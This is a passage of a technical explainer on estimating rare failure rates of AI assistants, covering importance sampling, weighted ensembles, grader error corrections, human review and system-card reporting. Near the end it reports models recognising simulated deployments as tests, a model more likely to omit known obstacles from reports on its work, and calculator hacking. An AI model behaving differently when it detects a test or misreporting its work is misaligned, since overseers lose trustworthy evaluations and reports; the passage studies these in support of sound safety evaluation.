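Jones and colleagues assume that the tested prompts and the future prompts come from the same distribution. Their test prompts came from a model instructed to elicit dangerous information, so the experiment forecasts what would happen if that model wrote many more prompts, not if ordinary users sent 90,000 messages.

The same limit applies to the invented assistant's challenge set. A line fitted to its 400 prompts could at best forecast the riskiest of 1,000,000 prompts written by the same people in the same way. If only 1 in 10,000 real conversations resembled these prompts, a month's traffic would contain 100 such conversations, and the correct *n* would be 100 instead of 1,000,000. Even a forecast fitted to random conversations can fail if users change what they ask, or if attackers adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

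### Importance sampling over answers

Tail extrapolation requires an elicitation probability for every tested prompt, and measuring small ones by direct sampling takes many answers. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They keep the prompt fixed and draw answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, rather than selecting risky conversations and weighting them by their chance of selection. They then weight each answer by how likely the real model would have been to write it.

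For a prompt *c* and *k* answers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ from the altered model, the estimated elicitation probability is

(1/*k*) × [*h*(*x*₁) *P*(*x*₁|*c*)/*Q*(*x*₁|*c*) + … + *h*(*x*ₖ) *P*(*x*ₖ|*c*)/*Q*(*x*ₖ|*c*)]

Here *P* is the probability of the answer under the real model, *Q* is its probability under the altered model, and *h* is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered model fails 20% of the time. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 100 failures. If the real model is 0.0005 times as likely as the altered model to write each of them, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. Finding one failure by sampling the real model directly would take 10,000 answers on average.

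The estimate is right on average only if the altered model has some chance of writing every failing answer that the real model could write. This is the *support condition*. It can hold formally and still give little protection. Suppose the real model's failures, 10 per 100,000 answers, are of two kinds:

| Kind of failure | Real model, per 100,000 answers | Altered model | Weight of each failure |
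|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20% | 0.0003 |
| B | 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 40 |

A sample of 500 altered answers would almost certainly contain no failures of kind B. The estimate would then be about 6 per 100,000, and one could not tell from the failures in the sample that anything was missing. If a single failure of kind B appeared, its weight would raise the estimate to about 8%, or 800 times the true rate.

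In experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The reduction was largest for the rarest failures. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user, and for invented facts.

The reference values came from 10,000 directly sampled answers per prompt. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears once on average in that many answers, so those values are imprecise. The comparison also excludes prompts for which direct sampling found no failures, where importance sampling would be most useful. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 therefore have little direct support. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first.

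An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to get past safeguards. Some rewrites changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. That was the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, so the typical effect is smaller.

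The team also used the estimates from 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so rewrites of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the risks of entirely different requests would be a harder test.

### Methods from autumn 2026

*Weighted ensemble sampling* estimates rare failures without an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel with the real model, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy answers in small groups that seem likely to fail and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final weights of the failing answers add up to the estimated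 elicitation probability.

Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 1/1,000, and 10 of them look suspicious. The evaluator replaces these 10 with 500 copies, which split their total weight of 0.01 equally, and keeps 500 of the others. If 25 of the copies fail once completed and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.01/500, or 0.05%. At that rate, a direct sample of 1,000 answers would contain half a failure on average.

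The estimate is right on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but poor groups make it less precise. In one test, a small model wrote stories in which toxic content appeared about once in 80,000 answers. Compared with direct sampling, the best grouping was about twice as efficient, grouping only by how toxic the unfinished story looked was 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, estimates from separate runs varied by more than the rate itself.

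The main advantage of weighted ensemble is that its estimates are more accurate when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the answers, which made the failure about seven times as common. Weighted ensemble estimates from the same answers were off by 1% to 14%, while Angell and colleagues' method was off by 58%. The altered model used in that method had concentrated on the original failure and rarely wrote the answers that counted as failures only under the lower threshold.

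The other two methods use altered models to try to save more computation. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reduced total computation by a factor of more than 800 on average for events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. That total includes preparing the altered model. They tested simple events, such as whether a certain token appeared, because they needed to know the true probabilities. The two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

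Yang and colleagues also give a formula that shows when an altered model helps. If the true probability is *μ* and the evaluator draws *N* answers, the variance of the estimate is

(*μ*²/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *χ*²/*r*]

where *r* is the altered model's failure rate. The term *χ*² measures how differently the two models distribute their failures, and it is zero if the altered model makes every failing answer more likely by the same factor. In the example with failures A and B, *r* is 20%. Kind B makes up 40% of the real model's failures but only 0.0005% of the altered model's, so *χ*² is about 32,000. The altered model would need about 16 times as many answers as direct sampling for the same precision. With a *χ*² of zero, it would need about 2,500 times fewer. Raising the failure rate is therefore useful only if the altered model still fails in the same ways as the real one.

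*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) instead measures the failure rate in an altered model and extrapolates back to the real one. It estimates how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate falls as the alteration weakens, and assumes that it keeps falling in a straight line. The method builds on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, but needs graded answers at only one strength of alteration rather than several.

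Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. Each batch had 1,024 graded answers and a larger number of ungraded ones, and ALE worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, on short coding tasks. When the altered model reproduced few of the real model's failures, importance sampling could be badly wrong. In one task, its estimate was about 77 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. ALE also had large errors, including one estimate that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high. Evaluators can calculate both estimates from the same answers and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

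| Method | What it needs | Reported saving over direct sampling | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights and examples of the failure | 10 to 20 times fewer answers, at about 1 in 10,000 | The altered model rarely fails in some of the real model's ways |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Access to the real model's internal activations and a score for unfinished answers | About 2 times at best, at about 1 in 80,000 | The groups don't separate promising answers from harmless ones |
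| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights, extra training and a signal related to the failure | Over 800 times less computation, below 1 in 10 million | The signal overlooks some kinds of failure |
| ALE | Two versions of the model and their token probabilities | About 1,000 graded answers instead of up to hundreds of thousands, at about 1 in 100,000 | The logarithm of the failure rate does not fall in a straight line |

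The savings can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods were tested on different failures, and an equally good method will show a larger saving when the failure rate is 1 in a billion than when it is 1 in 10,000.

### What must still come from real use

The methods supply different parts of the sum that makes up the natural rate, in which *w* is a kind of prompt's share of use and *f* its failure rate:

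| Method | What it supplies | What must come from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over answers, weighted ensembles and ALE | *f* for the tested prompts | The prompts, or the *w* of each kind |
| Tail extrapolation | The highest *f* among many more prompts from the same source | A random sample of prompts to start from |
| Methods for rare prompts | The share of inputs that cause the failure, in a specified distribution | A distribution that matches what users send |

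*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining the methods in the first two rows by measuring elicitation probabilities accurately on a few prompts, then extrapolating to many more. A developer can also estimate the natural rate by averaging the elicitation probabilities of a uniform random sample of conversations.

For the rare answer at the start of this section, measuring elicitation probabilities could take far fewer answers than direct counting. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 10 with the common prompt. If the developer could measure the elicitation probability of each of these exactly, at 1 in 100,000, the average over the sample would be about 10 × 0.00001/1,000, or 1 in 10 million. This estimate would have a standard error of about 30%, because the number of such conversations varies by chance. Direct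 counting would need about 100 million conversations for the same precision. Even if measuring the probabilities took 10,000 answers per conversation, the total would be only 10 million answers.

The developer would learn almost nothing about the rare prompt from the same 1,000 conversations. By the rule of three, a kind of prompt that never appears in the sample could still make up to 0.3% of use. If the assistant always failed on it, the natural rate could be as high as 300 per 100,000. Without further assumptions, the developer can lower that bound only by sampling more conversations, not by generating more answers to the same 1,000.

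## When graders and safety classifiers make mistakes

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the grader's labels are correct. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless case in a thousand barely affects the result on a challenge set, but on a random sample, where real failures are rare, its false flags can outnumber them many times over.

### One grader on two test sets

A grader's *sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its *precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of its flags that are real failures. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that precision depends on how common failures are, while sensitivity and the false-positive rate do not.

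Suppose the invented assistant's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% on both kinds of test set. On average, it would give these results:

| | Random sample | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100,000 | 400 |
| Real failures | 7 | 80 |
| Real failures flagged | 6.3 | 72 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 100 | 0.3 |
| Positive predictive value | 6% | 99.6% |
| True failure rate | 7 per 100,000 | 20% |
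| Measured failure rate | 106 per 100,000 | 18.1% |

The grader misses 8 of the 80 failures in the challenge set, so the measured failure rate there is slightly too low. In the random sample of real use, it raises about 100 false alarms, which make the measured rate 15 times too high. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe the same pattern at Pinterest. If 0.1% of views went to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would nearly double the measured rate. Pinterest therefore writes its grading instructions to minimize false positives while maintaining a minimum level of recall.

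A developer who checked this grader only on the challenge set would probably not notice the problem, because the grader has a 73% chance of flagging none of the set's 320 harmless answers. By the rule of three, flagging none would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.9%, or 900 false alarms per 100,000 conversations. To show that the false-positive rate is below the natural rate of 7 per 100,000, the developer would need about 43,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

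The best grader for a challenge set may also be a poor choice for a random sample. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of harmless cases left unflagged. In their simulations, this method found the grader that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the simulations covered only violation rates from 1% to 50%. Suppose grader X has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, while grader Y has 80% and 0.01%. X has the higher balanced accuracy. But at 7 failures per 100,000 cases, X would need about 46 times as many cases as Y to estimate the natural rate equally precisely, even if the developer knew both graders' error rates exactly.

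Some real graders must raise far fewer false alarms than the invented one. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's deployment, the grader flagged only 1.7 of every 100,000 replies for calculator hacking, so it raised at most that many false alarms. Most of those flags could still be false, and the team describes its graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

A grader's false positives can make a simulation look more accurate than it is, even if the same grader is used before and after a release. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 replies both times. If the true failure rates per 100,000 replies are 2 in the simulation and 7 in real use, the measured rates will be 12 and 17. The true rates differ by a factor of 3.5, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only about 1.4.

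### Correcting the measured rate

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can calculate the true rate from the measured one. Write *p* for the true failure rate, *F* for the share of cases flagged, *s* for sensitivity and *a* for the false-positive rate. The flags consist of real failures that the grader caught and harmless cases that it wrongly flagged:

*F* = *sp* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

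*p* = (*F* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*)

For the invented assistant, this is (0.001063 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00007, or 7 per 100,000, which is correct. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate ruins the result:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected natural rate |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 18 per 100,000 |
| 0.10% | 7 per 100,000 |
| 0.11% | −4 per 100,000 |

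A negative failure rate is impossible, but reporting it as zero would be worse than reporting no estimate, because readers would take the zero as evidence of safety. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate only from 7 to 7.9 per 100,000.

The developer would have to check about 384,000 harmless conversations by hand to know the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points. A random sample of that size would contain about 27 failures, so the reviewers could estimate the natural failure rate without the grader.

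Calibrating the grader on the challenge set would make the estimate worse. If the grader flags none of the 320 harmless answers, the estimated false-positive rate is zero and the corrected natural rate is 118 per 100,000, further from the truth than the uncorrected 106. If it flags one, the corrected rate is about −230 per 100,000.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader. Apart from small adjustments, it uses this variance:

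[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*h* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*k*] / (*s* − *a*)²

Here *n* is the number of cases the grader labeled, and *h* and *k* are the numbers of harmless cases and failures that people also labeled. With 100,000 graded conversations and the challenge set for calibration, the standard error is about 197 per 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate, so grading more conversations would barely reduce it. Even if the developer knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would still be 11.5 per 100,000, because the number of false alarms varies by chance.

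Lee and colleagues also give a rule for how many hand-labeled cases should be failures and how many should be harmless. Here the rule would give about 94 harmless cases per failure, while the challenge set has four. But the rule approximates the true rate with the measured rate, which works poorly when most flags are false. Minimizing the variance with the true rate gives about 1,500 harmless cases per failure.

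By their analysis, a calibrated grader is most likely to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone when about half of the answers fail. For the invented assistant, the grader could do this only if its false-positive rate were below about 5 per 100,000.

### When a correction carries over to other data

*Prediction-powered inference*, another correction, starts with the grader's measured rate and adds the average difference between human and grader labels on a smaller set that people have also labeled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it and a related method with the Rogan-Gladen correction and finds both more precise. But the human-labeled set must resemble the set whose failure rate is being estimated. On the challenge set, human labels give a failure rate of 20% and grader labels give 18.1%. Adding that 1.9-point difference to the grader's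 rate on random conversations would give about 2,000 failures per 100,000.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when failure rates differ between the two sets, as long as the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. But these may differ between challenge prompts and ordinary conversations. A harmless answer to a challenge prompt often discusses a dangerous subject carefully, and a grader may be more likely to flag it than an answer about a recipe.

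The grader's error rates can also differ between models. Suppose two versions of the assistant both fail in 7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the grader wrongly flags 0.10% of the old version's harmless conversations and 0.12% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes longer answers. If the developer uses the old false-positive rate to correct both results, the new version's corrected failure rate will be 29 per 100,000, and it will seem to fail about four times as often as the old version.

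Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that in tests on biology questions, one grader distinguished right from wrong answers much better for Qwen 2.5 than for Gemma 3. Using one model's calibration for both put the models in the wrong order, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating the grader's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share a calibration. When failures are rare, even a difference in error rates too small for that check to detect could change the result.

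*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many grader labels and assumes limits on the grader's error rates. Those limits would have to be very narrow to give a useful estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. If the developer knew only that the invented grader's false-positive rate was between 0.05% and 0.1%, the natural rate could be from 7 to 63 per 100,000.

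### Reviewing the flags and some of the rest

The developer can avoid estimating the false-positive rate by having people check the flags:

1. Draw a random sample and run the grader on every case, saving its scores.
2. Have people review every flagged case and discard the false alarms.
3. Have people review a random sample of the unflagged cases, with a known inclusion probability for each. This sample can include more of the cases that the grader nearly flagged.
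4. Count each confirmed flag once and each failure among the unflagged cases by its weight, the inverse of its inclusion probability. Divide the total by the size of the original sample.
5. Calculate the uncertainty for both groups and include both in the interval.

In a sample of 100,000 of the assistant's conversations, people would review about 106 flags and confirm 6. Suppose they also read 5,000 of the unflagged conversations and find no failures, as would happen about 97% of the time. The estimate is 6 per 100,000. The 97.5% upper bounds are 13 per 100,000 for failures that the grader flags and 74 for those it misses. Adding them gives an upper bound of 87 per 100,000 on the natural rate, with at least 95% confidence. Reading 20,000 unflagged conversations instead, and again finding no failures, would lower this bound to about 31.

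Reviewing the flags therefore solves the problem of false alarms with little reading, but showing that the grader misses few failures still takes a lot. The challenge set can help if the developer assumes that the grader catches real failures as often as challenge failures. In the whole month, the grader would catch about 63 of the 70 failures. Dividing 63 by the 90% sensitivity measured on the challenge set gives 70, with a range of about 66 to 78 from the uncertainty in that sensitivity. If real failures are subtler and the grader catches only half of them, the 63 confirmed failures imply a total of 126.

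When cases come in related groups, such as conversations from one user, the developer can again calculate the interval by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. People had labeled 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate an interval, the team drew 82 papers at random with all their comments, drew new values for the grader's two accuracy rates, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A developer who resamples users would redraw the results of both reviews each time.

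Human review can change the results substantially even when the finding is fairly common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of substance misuse and other problems in UK police logs. The model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of cases, but human review and statistical correction lowered the estimate to 5.0%. Some of the model's errors were obvious, such as treating hotel stays as homelessness. Only one person did the reviewing, so the study could not measure how often another reviewer would have disagreed.

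The reviewers also need to apply the same definition of failure as the grader. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), graders appeared to raise false alarms on answers that avoided a planted error. People reviewed 25 of these flags and found no clear false alarms. The grader had found a different, real error in 22 cases, the reference label was wrong in two, and one case was unclear.

Reviewers should use the same procedure for flagged and unflagged cases, without knowing which are which. Across 218 evaluations of medical diagnostic tests, studies overstated accuracy when researchers checked positive and negative results by different methods, or when the person making the final diagnosis knew the test result. A developer would make the first mistake by having experts review flagged conversations and only skimming the rest.

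### Human reviewers and rare failures

People reading thousands of harmless conversations may overlook the few failures among them. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this with radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Over nine months, the researchers secretly added 50 breast images with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work. Cancer was still present in only about 1% of all cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 added cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

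The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two conditions. Evans and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, since people should be more careful with what they believe are real patients. Laboratory experiments with simpler images also support their interpretation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people in one such experiment missed 7% of targets when one in two images contained a target, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did.

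Evans and colleagues describe earlier laboratory work by Gur's group in which radiologists distinguished abnormal images from normal ones equally well whether disease was rare or common. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, then reanalyzed data from 14 readers and found that their confidence ratings did change with the frequency of disease. Readers who are just as skilled when a disease is rare may still require stronger evidence before reporting it, which leads them to miss more cases and raise fewer false alarms.

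Expectations about how common abnormalities are may have little effect on their own. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues studied such expectations by giving 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images, half of them abnormal. Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports that researchers found no evidence that these expectations affected expert readers' skill. Telling reviewers that failures are common may therefore not be enough to prevent misses.

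A developer can adapt the method of Evans and colleagues to measure the share of failures that people reviewing AI conversations miss, which may not be 30%. It can secretly add known failures to the unflagged conversations, count how many of them the reviewers find, and exclude the added failures from the estimate of the natural rate. Failures from the challenge set would work if they are about as hard to recognize as real ones.

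### When the system being tested is a detector

Developers also use classifiers to block harmful answers or to alert staff when an agent misbehaves. In these cases, the evaluator wants to measure the classifier's own errors. If the invented assistant's developer used its grader as a filter, it would block about 63 of the month's 70 failures, but also about 1,000 harmless conversations.

An evaluator needs a test set enriched with failures to measure such a filter's sensitivity. The challenge set's 80 failures give a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 81% to 96%, whereas finding 80 failures by random sampling would take more than 1.1 million conversations. The estimate applies only to failures like those in the set. If the developer chose the cases because an earlier filter had missed them, the set may make the new filter look worse than it is.

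Random cases are better for estimating the false-positive rate. In 10,000 random conversations, the filter would raise about 10 false alarms, which would put the rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. People would need to review only the flagged conversations, because nearly all the others are harmless. Estimating the predictive value takes a larger sample, since 10,000 conversations would probably contain one real failure or none.

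A recent medical imaging competition called RARE25 showed how far predictive value can fall. Eleven teams built systems to find early cancer in images of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full test set contained 23,176 images without early cancer and 3,232 with it, so about 12% were positive, far more than in routine screening. To imitate real conditions, the organizers repeatedly drew samples from the test set with 100 negative images for every positive one.

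The organizers compared the systems at thresholds where each found 90% of the cancers. The best team's predictive value was 32% on the full test set but 3.5% at the realistic ratio, where no team reached 4%. At 3.5%, doctors would see about 28 false alarms for every real cancer.

The rarity of cancer alone explains this drop. A predictive value of 32% on the full set implies that the best system flagged about 27% of normal images. At the same false-positive rate, with 100 normal images for each positive one, the predictive value would be about 3.3%, close to the reported figure. For half of the flags to be correct at that ratio, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.9%.

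In one team's own tests, the system scored 0.946 for ranking positive images above normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a separate development set, the score fell to 0.771. This score does not depend on how common cancer is, so the fall suggests that rarity was not the only problem and that the new images were also harder for the system. An evaluator cannot correct for such a difference by changing the assumed frequency of failures.

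Studies of diagnostic tests show how the choice of cases can cause this kind of error. They often measure accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. In the 218 evaluations, studies that compared sick patients with a separate control group gave odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). An overestimate of that size could make a test with 84% sensitivity and a 16% false-positive rate look like one with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate.

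A later analysis of 487 studies found an even larger factor of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. Only five studies used that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The effect probably arises because severe disease is easier to detect and healthy people rarely have conditions that resemble it. A safety classifier would have the same advantage if its test set contained only blatant failures and obviously harmless conversations. A challenge set can instead understate the classifier's accuracy if its harmless cases are unusually similar to failures.

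Enrichment does not cause this bias if the positive and negative cases come from the same population. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein. They repeatedly drew smaller samples with one to four patients without a clot for each patient with a clot. The predictive value of a common blood test was 0.30 in the full group and typically the same in the smaller samples. A developer can do the same by sampling both failures and harmless cases from real traffic with known probabilities. Cases written to fool the classifier would still be a separate test of its sensitivity to attack.

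## Writing up the results and deciding on them

The invented assistant's developer now has an estimate of the natural rate and a set of challenge failure rates. Later readers, such as a regulator or the team that tests the next version, will need to know which cases each number describes. The safest format is two tables with no combined total.

### A form with two tables

The table for the random sample describes the population as well as the result. The entries below come from the earlier sample of 100,000 conversations, in which people reviewed every flagged case and 5,000 unflagged ones:

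| Random-prevalence sample | Invented assistant |
|---|---|
| System tested | Current version, with the safeguards that users have |
| Sampling frame | All 1,000,000 conversations |
| Exclusions | None |
| Dates | June 1 to 30, 2026 |
| Unit | Conversation |
| Number of cases | 100,000, drawn uniformly |
| Failures | 6 confirmed among 106 flagged conversations, none in the 5,000 unflagged ones |
| Natural rate | 6 per 100,000 |
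| 95% interval | 2.2 to 13 per 100,000 for failures that the grader flags; upper bound of 87 for all failures |
| Grader error | 100 false alarms, removed by reviewers; the grader caught 90% of the failures in the challenge set |

The row for the system tested matters because developers often test a model without the filters used in the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives forecasts for the model alone and states that violations should be rarer in the real product. Settings matter too, because they differ between tests. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, but many of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra are for maximum reasoning effort.

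The other table has a column for each challenge stratum. Suppose the developer's 400 prompts came from two sources:

| Challenge stratum | Direct requests | Replayed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rule | First message asks for prohibited help on the sensitive subject | Past conversation in which the assistant failed, cut off just before the failure |
| Origin | Written by red-teamers | Reported by users |
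| Models used for selection | None | The previous version |
| Prompts | 250 | 150 |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Failures | 30 | 50 |
| Challenge failure rate | 12% | 33% |
| 95% interval (Wilson) | 8.5% to 16.6% | 26.3% to 41.2% |

People labeled all 400 answers, so grader error does not affect this table. The table omits the overall rate of 20% because that rate depends on the mix of prompts. If the developer had collected 150 direct requests and 250 replayed failures, the same assistant would have scored about 25%.

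Each interval applies only to other prompts that meet the same entry rule. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a test set. The system should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from it.

The developer may add a third table for a weighted estimate if every case in the estimate came from the sampling frame with a known inclusion probability above zero. Neither challenge stratum meets this condition. The table should list the inclusion probability, labels and failures for each group, and the largest weight.

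### The GPT-5.6 system card

OpenAI came close to this format in its system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026. One subsection gives scores on challenging prompts and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The next subsection forecasts natural rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, by deployment simulation. The two subsections point to different problems:

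| Category | GPT-5.5 on challenging prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging prompts | Forecast change in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.6% failures | 5.2% failures | Up 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Gore | 20.0% failures | 29.2% failures | None reported as significant |

A reader who saw only the challenge scores would worry about gore and not about sexual content. The forecast suggests the opposite.

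Both warnings are hard to assess from the card. All seven gore scores are multiples of 1/65, so the test probably had 65 prompts, of which GPT-5.5 failed on 13 and Sol on 19. The 95% interval for Sol's failure rate would then be about 20% to 41%, so Sol may be no worse than GPT-5.5. There is stronger evidence that the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, are worse than GPT-5.5, because they failed on 40% and 41.5% of the prompts.

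For the forecasts, OpenAI compared a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both simulations would tend to cancel out. It then applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split of failures at least as uneven as the observed one if both models had the same rate. OpenAI counted a change as significant if this probability was below 10%, and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten independent categories, no real changes and a 10% false-positive rate per test, at least one change would still appear significant 65% of the time, and two or more would 26% of the time. OpenAI found two significant changes, the rise in sexual content and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%.

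The strength of this evidence also depends on the sample size. If OpenAI simulated 100,000 replies with each model, the rates for sexual content correspond to about 50 and 70 failures, and chance would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. With a million replies each, there would be about 500 and 700 failures, and chance would produce such a difference less than once in ten million comparisons. The text of the subsection does not give the sample size. Compared with the form, it contains the following:

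| Item | Text of the GPT-5.6 forecast |
|---|---|
| System tested | GPT-5.6 Sol, judged on the model's own outputs |
| Sampling frame | GPT-5.5 conversations in ChatGPT, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models |
| Exclusions | Conversations that include images or other media |
| Dates | Not given |
| Unit | Conversation turn |
| Number of cases and failures | Not given |
| Rate | Given, for example 8.6 per 100,000 for harassment |
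| Interval for the rate | Not given |
| Grader error | A warning that labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors, without figures |

The unit of measurement is also slightly unclear. OpenAI writes that it sampled uniformly among conversations and regenerated the final reply, but it reports rates per turn. If it drew one reply from each conversation, replies in short conversations would count too heavily in those rates.

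The card includes a useful check that the form lacks. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories.

OpenAI concluded that the rise in sexual content was notable but that the absolute rate was low and the model met its "safety bar." OpenAI did not state in that subsection what rate would have been too high to meet the bar.

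### Later system cards

OpenAI published less about natural rates two months later. The GPT-6 Astra card still has a section on challenging prompts, with the same warning, but no corresponding forecast for disallowed content in ChatGPT. The only deployment simulation listed in its contents covers coding tasks inside the company. The model-safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists tests with challenging prompts, tests for users under 18 and tests with images, but again no forecast.

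The coding forecasts are better documented than the GPT-5.6 chat forecasts because OpenAI gives the counts. A reader can calculate a 95% interval of 43 to 88 per 100,000 from Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks. In a similar comparison on 50,319 tasks, the smaller GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur at most about 3% of the time.

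A write-up of simulated cases should also report how often the models seemed to recognize the simulation as a test, as OpenAI's does. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI removed all tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it noticed the test, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

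Summaries tend to omit these details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports "roughly half as many flags" as for Sol in more than 54,000 tasks, but gives neither model's rate. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, describes the new models as similar to Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when they report on their work. Users cannot tell from that comparison alone how often they will receive a report that omits a known obstacle.

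Other developers are making their tests harder too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new, harder tests of the model's safeguards. A lower score on a harder test would not mean that a model had become less safe, so developers need to report when the prompts changed.

### Misleading statements and how to correct them

Most misleading statements about these results leave out the population, the starting rate or the uncertainty. The examples below use the invented assistant, except for the last, which uses the GPT-5.6 forecast:

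| Misleading statement | Problem | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
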